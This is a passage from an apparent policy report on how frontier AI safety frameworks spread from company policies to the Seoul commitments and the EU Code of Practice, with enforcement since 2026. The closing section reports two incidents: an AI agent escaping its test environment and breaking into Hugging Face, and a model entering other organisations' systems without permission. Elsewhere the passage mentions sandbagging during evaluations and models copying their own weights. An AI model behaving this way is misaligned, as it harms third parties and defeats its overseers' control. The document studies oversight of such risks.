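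Anthropic could still have influenced its rivals by going first. It showed that a company with investors and customers would adopt such a policy, which a nonprofit's outline could not show. After September 2023, an executive at OpenAI could no longer say that no serious competitor would accept a conditional pause, and employees who wanted such a policy had an example to cite. I give this effect more weight than copied text, at least for OpenAI, though it is harder to prove.

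Internal drafts or emails from OpenAI and Google DeepMind could settle whether staff began writing their safety policies in response to Anthropic, METR or the British government.

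## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024

By mid-May 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks, but most of the industry had not. On 21 May, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had each agreed to publish one. The pledge, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was not legally binding, but it set a deadline, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks at a tolerable level. It was an early test of whether other developers would adopt a practice that three rivals shared.

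### From the White House to Bletchley Park

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe the eight, in which the companies undertook to:

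1. have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous faults;
2. share information about risks with governments and other companies;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, their limitations and their proper uses;
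7. do research on risks to society;
8. use AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

A company could meet all eight commitments without ever saying which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release. In July the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leaders might never have had to act on them. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

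The British government added the missing part, "responsible capability scaling", that autumn, when it asked developers to report on nine areas. Six of the nine came from the White House list. The government's paper of 27 October explains that a company first sets risk thresholds, which limit how much risk it will accept. The company commits in advance to specific protections at each threshold, then assesses how much risk remains. It also prepares to pause training or restrict access to the model if the protections are not ready in time.

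The paper advised companies to define thresholds precisely enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. It also advised them to set lower warning thresholds, to avoid overshooting the real ones, and to tell the government when a model reached a threshold and again before deploying it. Some of its ideas came from older fields. For example, it suggested that a company might accept a risk only after reducing it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase familiar from British workplace safety law.

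The UK Government said it had consolidated ideas from research institutes, academics, companies and civil society, and its press release described capability scaling as something several companies were "already putting into action". "Several" was generous, since Anthropic's policy was five weeks old and OpenAI's framework was nearly two months away. But Anthropic's policy let officials present capability scaling as an existing practice rather than their own invention, which is how the race-to-the-top theory expects a first mover to help.

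At the British summit, held at Bletchley Park, four developers had also agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from April 2024, before the Seoul summit, that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. When the magazine asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

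Britain had few tools stronger than bringing companies together and asking them to sign commitments. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, note that it lacked America's direct influence over the AI industry and the EU's power to shape markets. It had also refrained from regulating the development of frontier models, while the EU was starting to do so.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

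AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which has eight numbered paragraphs on managing risk, accountability and transparency. Each company committed to publishing a safety framework before the AI summit in France in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it had chosen them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It would also describe its protections and what it would do if a model reached a threshold.

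Suppose a company decides it would be intolerable for a model to help novices make a biological weapon, and tests show that its new model can. The company adds protections and estimates the remaining risk. If it judges that risk to be below its threshold, it can carry on. If no available protections would bring the risk below the threshold, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The company sets the threshold, runs the tests and makes the final judgement itself. Under the commitments, home governments and other trusted actors should have input into the thresholds, but only "as appropriate", a phrase that appears four times in the eight paragraphs.

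The provisions on accountability and transparency are looser. Companies must assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to carrying out the commitments. They must tell the public how they are doing so, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing their risks and frameworks, so a company could meet this requirement by stating that none do.

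The table follows the six elements from the White House to Seoul.

| Element | White House, July 2023 | British paper, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | No, only reports on models | Suggests publishing summaries and thresholds | Yes, by February 2025 |
| Capability thresholds | None | Risk thresholds that observers can test | Thresholds of intolerable risk, which each company sets |
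| Safeguards tied to the thresholds | Security for weights, at no particular level | Specific protections for each threshold, chosen in advance | An account of how the company will choose protections |
| Halting condition | None | Preparations to pause | No development or deployment if protections cannot keep risk below the threshold |
| Outside checks | Outside testers attack models | External verification, such as independent audits | An explanation of any outside role |
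| Sanction for breach | None | None | None |

The Seoul halting condition is close to Anthropic's original pause commitment, and it went beyond what most signatories had promised before. But Anthropic's pause depended on whether particular security measures were in place, while the Seoul condition depends on a company's own estimate of the remaining risk, as OpenAI's first framework did. Anthropic had also promised to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, while the Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

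The commitments defined thresholds broadly enough to suit all three existing frameworks. Companies could base thresholds on a model's capabilities, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind did, or on estimates of risk and the safeguards in place, which suited OpenAI. The text did not name any particular danger, so each company could decide which severe risks to cover. But the next day, governments at the summit specifically recognised that a model's ability "to evade human oversight" could pose severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), and committed to working with companies on safeguards.

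### Who wrote the text

The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), does not say who drafted the commitments, but says that Britain and South Korea "secured" them. The Korean science minister, Lee Jong Ho, described a larger role for the companies, saying that they had established the commitments in collaboration with the two governments. The announcement says that the text built on the Bletchley agreements and other existing commitments, such as the White House commitments and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, which the G7 countries had drawn up for AI developers in 2023. It does not name any company's framework among these sources.

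The wording supports part of that account. Before its numbered paragraphs, the Seoul text lists eight "current best practices", which cover the same eight subjects as the White House commitments in the same order. The list was almost certainly based on the White House text. Both lists start with red teaming, followed by information sharing, then insider threats and unreleased weights, and end with society's or the world's greatest challenges.

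The source of the numbered paragraphs is less obvious. They share several ideas with the British paper, including preset thresholds, protections planned in advance and an assessment of "residual" risk. They do not use Anthropic's safety levels or Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". The British paper is the most likely immediate source, since Britain co-hosted the summit, though that paper drew partly on METR's idea and on what companies were doing.

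The companies' comments do not settle the question. Anna Makanju of OpenAI said the commitments would promote wider use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". Michael Sellitto of Anthropic called the commitments an important step but did not claim that his company's policy had been the model for them. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, welcomed the agreement to set "red lines" and praised Britain and South Korea for their leadership. These comments are weak evidence against a large role for Anthropic, because people offering congratulations in a press release seldom discuss who wrote what.

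Only three of the sixteen original signatories (19%) had a framework when they signed. Anthropic's example probably still helped, but governments evidently needed far fewer early adopters for a voluntary pledge than the 80% that Evan Hubinger had imagined for binding regulation.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

Four more companies joined the commitments shortly before the deadline: the chipmaker Nvidia, the American coding company Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. The official web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that the UK government added companies on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported a significant increase in the number of Chinese companies.

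A month after the deadline, in March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, showed that nine of the twenty signatories had not published a safety framework for severe risks. Nvidia published one later, and by December METR counted twelve frameworks. The twenty signatories then fell into three groups:

| Status in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
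| Published something narrower (2) | IBM, which summarised its existing practices; Samsung, which covered AI that runs on its devices |
| Published no framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, also count eight signatories that failed to keep the promise, including all three Chinese ones. They point out that the problem is not specific to China, since the eight also include Mistral, which is French, Inflection, which is American, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. At home, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, pledged in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before releasing them, and a Shanghai laboratory later wrote a fuller framework for developers to adopt.

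Zhang and colleagues' paper, presented in June 2026, uses the December count, so it may miss frameworks that companies have published since then. Existing frameworks have kept changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from 2026, the latest numbered 3.4. The Seoul text allows such changes if companies explain them publicly.

Some companies' published frameworks omit parts that the Seoul text called for. In December 2025 METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. The omissions vary by company. For example, Amazon and xAI have no condition for halting development, and Magic has none for halting deployment. Only six of the twenty signatories had all three parts: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three of these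 already had frameworks before Seoul, and Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026.

The excerpts that METR quotes also suggest that companies outside the original three may have borrowed from several sources. Amazon uses the term "Critical Capability Thresholds", which is very close to Google DeepMind's. Microsoft grades the capabilities it tracks as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI had graded risks, although other fields use similar scales. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold "and cannot be mitigated", which echoes the Seoul text. Cohere differs from the others by covering malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination instead of focusing on catastrophes.

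### SaferAI's assessment of the twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, examined the same twelve frameworks in more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each one against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It gives a score, quotations and reasons for all 780 combinations of company and criterion.

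The criteria cover four subjects. Risk identification covers how a company finds possible dangers, including ones nobody has listed. Risk analysis covers how much risk the company will accept, and whether it has turned that limit into measurable signs of danger with matching requirements for its protections. Risk treatment covers the protections themselves, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks.

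Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

| Subject | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
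| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The low scores partly reflect how hard the test was. Nuclear engineers have had decades to learn how to estimate the chance of an accident, but nobody can yet do this for a language model. SaferAI also took its criteria from a framework it had helped develop, so a company with a different view of good risk management would lose marks. The scorers used their judgement and assessed written commitments, which a company might exceed or ignore in practice.

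The peer ceiling is less open to these objections, because at least one company had already written down each of the practices behind it. Anthropic, the highest scorer, was still 20 points below the ceiling, so even it could learn a good deal from its rivals. The gap was widest in governance, where practices should be easiest to copy. Appointing an executive in charge of risk doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, but the median score for having one was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion. Of the others, only G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned anything similar, and they didn't describe it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

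This fits poorly with the race-to-the-top theory. Anthropic's practice was visible and fairly easy to adopt, yet most of its rivals' frameworks did not include it. Some of those companies may have such an executive without mentioning it, but outsiders can't see an undisclosed practice or hold the companies to it.

Stelling and colleagues also found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on saying how much risk they would tolerate. The companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Many wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing, and did not say who would make the final decision. Several measured their risks against those of competitors. If each company accepts whatever risk its rivals accept, imitation can also produce a race to the bottom.

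Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools for companies than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. They also found that some commitments had weakened in later versions without a clear justification.

### Whether companies kept their promises to the White House

A company could fail to follow a framework that scores well. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of what companies had done to meet the earlier White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For red teaming, for example, they asked separately whether a company had used its own staff, whether it had used outsiders, and whether the work had covered the promised risks.

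They then searched the sixteen signatories' own publications up to the end of 2024, and did not count leaks or press reports. A company got a point if it had published enough to show that it met the indicator. A zero could therefore mean that the company had broken its promise, or only that it had not published enough about what it was doing.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple had the lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), took the top six places. Those six were also among the first to sign, but they are large or well-funded developers with more to report, so their scores do not show that signing early made them behave better.

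The companies scored worst on the security of model weights. The average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, and some signatories mostly do not develop models. But theft of weights is one of the main dangers that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent. A year after Wang and colleagues' cut-off, METR found that eleven of the twelve frameworks contained commitments on weight security. Adding such a commitment is much easier than giving outsiders evidence that the company has acted on it.

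Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledge. The White House created no way to monitor what companies did, and much of the wording was too vague to establish what would count as success. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing, partly to show what they have changed because of the pledge. Their study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't separate the effect of signing from what the companies would have done anyway.

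### Did the pledge raise practice?

The Seoul pledge and its deadline probably led more companies to publish safety frameworks, perhaps with some help from the prospect of European regulation. Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks in the eight months between Anthropic's first policy and Seoul, but eight more signatories did in the ten months after Seoul. Companies such as Naver, G42 and Cohere had had plenty of time to follow Anthropic's example before the pledge but had not done so. In this case, companies outside the leading group seem to have responded more to governments than to a rival.

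The effect on what companies do is much less certain. Even a framework that scores 18% is more than most signatories had before, and it gives outsiders something to criticise. But many companies satisfied much of the Seoul text with general statements. The eight that missed the deadline altogether faced no penalty because the pledge did not include one.

Some who welcomed the commitments expected regulation too. In the British announcement, Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

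By 2026 legal deadlines had begun to prompt companies to publish safety frameworks, as the summit in France had a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached, but that these still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

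## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2025

The European compliance dates come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act gives little detail on frontier models, so developers turn to a code of practice that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter promise to write a safety framework, much as others did at Seoul, but now a regulator can demand the framework, ask whether the company follows it, and fine the company for breaking the Act. Anthropic says these frameworks build on its own responsible scaling policy (RSP). If so, a developer's template now has legal weight in one of the world's largest markets.

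### What the AI Act requires

The chapter covers general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Under the Act, such a risk comes from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

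Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the main provision, which gives the providers of these models four duties:

1. evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks on it;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Article 55 requires companies to reduce systemic risk, but it does not specify which tests to run or how much risk may remain. It also does not mention safety frameworks, capability thresholds or pauses.

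Article 56 leaves those questions to codes of practice, which outsiders draw up with help from the AI Office, part of the Commission. Legislators had good reason to do this, because methods for testing AI models change within months, while amending an EU law can take years. Article 56 also calls for codes to take account of "international approaches", so drafters could use texts such as the Seoul commitments even though they had no legal force.

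The four duties apply whether or not a company signs, but signing changes how it can show that it has met them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, which should involve less paperwork and give more legal certainty than other methods. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, according to *Article 55*, an unofficial copy of the provision. For example, a signatory that tests whether its model could help someone make biological weapons can point to the Code's rules on testing, while a company outside the Code has to persuade officials that its own method is good enough. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the opening objectives of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose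 AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

### Who wrote the Code

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and divided the work among four groups. The first handled transparency and copyright, and the other three produced the Safety and Security chapter. According to *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, those three dealt with assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and governance.

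Nine chairs and vice-chairs led these three groups. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes their backgrounds. Matthias Samwald is a professor in Austria who works on evaluating AI models, the researcher Yoshua Bengio had called for regulation at Seoul, and Marietje Schaake is a Stanford fellow with long experience of technology policy. Among the vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar co-founded Britain's AI Safety Institute and Alexander Zacherl joined it very early. Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, had co-written the history of British AI policy used in the previous section. Several drafters therefore knew the British approach well, and Britain had helped to produce the Seoul text.

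The drafters worked quickly. In the first draft, from November 2024, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues said they wanted to share their thinking as early as possible, and gave participants until noon on 28 November to comment. The chairs took comments on the second draft until 15 January 2025. They wrote in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had concentrated on clarifying the text and adding essential details because little time had passed since the first round. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March and was the basis for the final round. The chairs collected comments on it through a survey, the working groups and workshops for providers.

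Providers therefore had their own channel, in addition to those they shared with civil society and academics. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement that the safety chapter's chairs issued with the final text. The chairs credit feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. They mention "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but do not attribute any change to a particular company or group. The Commission had a reason to keep companies involved, since a voluntary code has little use if no leading developer signs it.

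Anthropic argued for flexibility when it announced that it intended to sign the Code. It wrote that companies were still working out how to assess the Code's systemic risks, and that different risks needed different methods. It also praised the industry's Frontier Model Forum for translating technical insights into policy. As an example of useful flexibility, it cited its own last-minute change to the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. A company can use this freedom to correct a bad rule or to relax one that is about to become burdensome, and a regulator has to be able to tell which is happening.

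### From a framework to a release decision

The final chapter contains ten commitments, which Samwald and colleagues break down into more specific measures. A provider must first write a framework that describes the levels of risk it recognises, called "systemic risk tiers", and the protections it would need at each one. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached, and explain who in the company is responsible for what. The provider must approve the framework internally at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. It must then review the framework at least once a year.

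The next step is to identify what could go wrong. Four dangers are compulsory for every provider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk they find, they write scenarios of how the harm might happen, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of numbers or only a word such as "moderate".

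The rules on testing are more exact. Testers must be at least as good at getting dangerous help from the model as the attackers in the scenario would be, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most tests, which makes it harder for a company to fit them into the last few days before a launch.

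The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It sets the risk tiers itself, but they must be measurable, and for each of the four risks that every provider must assess, at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The provider must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements to the model and the failure of safeguards. It can go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable.

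Suppose tests show that a company's new model helps novices plan a biological attack, which the company has said is unacceptable without strong protections. The company adds a filter that blocks such requests and trains the model to refuse them. It then identifies and analyses the risk again and decides whether it is now acceptable. If the company still finds the risk unacceptable, it must not proceed, and if the model is already on sale, the company must restrict or withdraw it as necessary.

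A separate commitment covers security against theft. A provider has to say which attackers its defences are meant to stop, and these must include insiders and serious criminal groups. The glossary describes the outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Insiders include employees, infiltrators and AI models that might copy their own weights. Appendices list 25 to 30 measures, such as encrypting the weights and checking the backgrounds of staff who can reach them. A provider that skips one generally has to achieve the same objective in another way.

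Before release, the provider sends the AI Office a Model Report, in which it must justify its decision to proceed and state what conditions would invalidate that justification. It also includes all relevant test results, with at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. The provider updates the report every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. Under certain conditions, it can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version immediately.

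The rules on governance require providers to assign responsibility from the board down to operational teams. One way to comply is to give an executive the job of monitoring systemic risk and keep that person out of research and product development. When something goes wrong, the provider has to report it by a fixed deadline, which starts when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
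|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider sends updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

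### How the Code differs from company practice

Most of this would have been familiar to someone who had worked with an RSP. The closest comparison is version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which was in force when the Commission published the Code.

| Element | Anthropic's version 2.2 | The Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | The full policy is public | The AI Office gets the full text; the public gets a summary if it helps to assess or reduce risk |
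| Capability thresholds | For weapons and AI research | Companies set their own measurable tiers, for at least four dangers |
| Safeguards tied to the thresholds | Standards for use and for security | A high-level description of the protections for each tier, plus a list of security measures |
| Halting condition | Restrict use or pause training if safeguards are missing, with an exception if rivals are reckless | Do not proceed unless the company finds the risk acceptable |
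| Outside checks | A review of procedures about once a year | Independent tests before release, with exceptions, and access for the AI Office |
| Sanction for breach | None | Fines under the AI Act |

The Code's requirements for outside evaluation go well beyond what companies had promised. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of the Code with company policies, OpenAI commits to using independent evaluators "when warranted". The Code makes outside testing the default. Evaluators get free access after release, including to a version of the model with few safeguards, and providers may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. A provider can block or delay publication for at most 30 business days, unless publishing sooner would be exceptionally dangerous.

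Governance was already the area where companies' frameworks lagged furthest behind the best. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of internal or external audit functions in Meta's or xAI's framework. xAI also argued that the benefits of deploying a model might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identified, and did not explain how it made deployment decisions. A signatory to the Code must explain such decisions to the AI Office and assign someone to assure the board that its risk management works.

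The Code also covers more dangers than most companies' frameworks did. Signatories must assess harmful manipulation, for instance, which Anthropic's policy left out. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's December 2025 comparison, only Google DeepMind's includes counterparts to all four of the Code's dangers. That version of DeepMind's framework dates from September 2025, two months after the Code, so the Code may have influenced it. METR found that only seven of the twelve frameworks included plans to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, which the Code requires.

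The Code is weaker in other respects. Most importantly for the race to the top, companies give much of the information to the regulator and not to the public. Rivals can't copy practices they can't see, and recruits and journalists can't put pressure on a company over a document they haven't read. Publishing less does let companies give officials details that would help attackers or competitors if published, but it also makes the result depend more on how well the AI Office does its job.

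The Code also gives providers several exceptions. One waives outside testing of a model for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which the provider judges partly by comparing their benchmark scores. If each new model could serve as the reference for the next, many small increases in danger might escape outside testing. To limit this problem, the Code requires a reference model to have been through the full assessment or to have reached the market before the Code was published. However, the second option lets older models serve as references without the full assessment, so long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think them unacceptably risky.

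A provider is also exempt from the security commitment if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is freely available. But one company can then remove a security requirement from its rivals by openly releasing a powerful model. Anthropic's original policy ruled out a similar excuse in assessments of how dangerous its own models were.

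### Does the Code build on Anthropic's policy?

Anthropic claimed that the Code sets a baseline through mandatory frameworks that "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". This could mean that the drafters worked from Anthropic's text, or only that they developed an idea that Anthropic was the first company to put into practice. There is little evidence that they worked from the text itself.

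The Code's recitals refer to the AI Act and to principles such as proportionality and precaution, but they don't name any company's policy. The chairs' statement mentions Anthropic's Claude as a model that the chapter would cover, and Anthropic as one of the companies from which the British AI institute had recruited staff, but it does not mention the RSP. For guidance on security, the drafters point to a report on securing model weights from RAND, whose researchers had also helped Anthropic.

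The Code's vocabulary isn't evidence of Anthropic's influence either. The Code has no AI Safety Levels. It uses terms such as "risk acceptance criteria" and "assurance", and divides duties between executives, boards and auditors, in a way that is closer to the practice of banks and other regulated industries. One passage resembles the Seoul commitments more than the RSP. At Seoul, companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part in their assessments. The Code requires a framework to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to proceed.

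Two details of the Code resemble Anthropic's first policy. Providers must run lighter tests at preset points, which they can define by time or training compute, as Anthropic did. They must also define a tier that their model has not yet reached, much as Anthropic promised to stay one safety level ahead. Anthropic had dropped that promise before the final Code appeared. The drafters could also have found similar ideas in METR's outline, the British government's 2023 paper or OpenAI's risk grades.

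The evidence better supports the weaker reading of Anthropic's claim. Article 55 required companies to assess and reduce risk, but it did not require them to write a framework with tiers and planned protections. That form came from elsewhere, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all used it before drafting of the Code began. Stelling and colleagues, who graded the companies harshly and have no reason to flatter them, write that legislation uses the frameworks "as a source and point of reference". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise write in the International AI Safety Report that a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn existing practices into legal requirements. Bengio was ultimately responsible for that report and chaired one of the Code's working groups, so the description carries some weight, although it doesn't single out Anthropic or the Code.

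Company frameworks as a group therefore probably shaped the Code, but it probably would not look very different if the drafters had never read Anthropic's framework. They already had the Seoul text. Anthropic's example may have helped to produce that text, but many others had contributed to the template by 2025.

The Code gives companies' example a formal role in future. Its glossary defines "best practice" as whatever providers of these models accept as the best way of assessing and reducing risk, and the "state of the art" as going beyond that. Signatories often have to meet the higher standard. If one company develops a much better test for dangerous biological knowledge, the test may at first count as state of the art. Once most providers accept it, it becomes best practice, and the state of the art has to move further ahead. According to the recitals, a cheaper method that is at least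 as safe also deserves consideration for wider adoption. This is close to the race to the top as Amodei describes it, with a regulator to encourage companies that lag behind. But a definition that depends on what providers accept could also hold standards down if the leading companies all became less careful.

The Code can also influence developers' safety practices. METR, whose outline helped start the process, has written a sample framework that any developer can adapt for free. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on what companies had published.

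### Who signed

In April 2026, the Commission's list of companies that had signed the Code had 28 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The safety chapter is relevant to only some of the signatories, because many are small firms and the chapter concerns only providers of the most advanced models. The chairs drafted it assuming that about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations.

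Nine of the twenty companies that joined the Seoul commitments had signed at least the safety chapter. One of them was Mistral, which by December 2025 had not published the framework it promised at Seoul. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, it must now provide a framework to a regulator that can request it.

Meta was the most prominent company that did not sign. It is one of the few companies whose own framework had thresholds and halting conditions, so its decision does not mean that it rejects all frameworks. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu also did not sign. Any of them that offers a sufficiently advanced model in the EU has the same duties under Article 55 as a signatory, but cannot rely on the Code to show that it complies.

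Outside reactions to the chapter were hopeful. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might shape expectations elsewhere. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary published by AI Frontiers two days after the Code, predicted that it would push developers towards safer practices. Both appeared before any company was subject to enforcement.

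### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the year in between as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can now request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, 3% is €600 million.

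The AI Office used its powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A provider that sends incorrect or misleading information risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

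The safety requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned two incidents from the summer, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, had got out of its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. One of Anthropic's newer models had also entered the systems of three other organisations without permission. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and demanded more. Under a purely voluntary system, it would have had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

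Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. The Code's lifecycle rules cover development as well as release, and its list of reportable incidents includes cyberattacks. But the Code is only a way to show compliance with the Act, so it can't extend the Commission's powers to an event the Act doesn't cover.

In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' reports, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about these environments.

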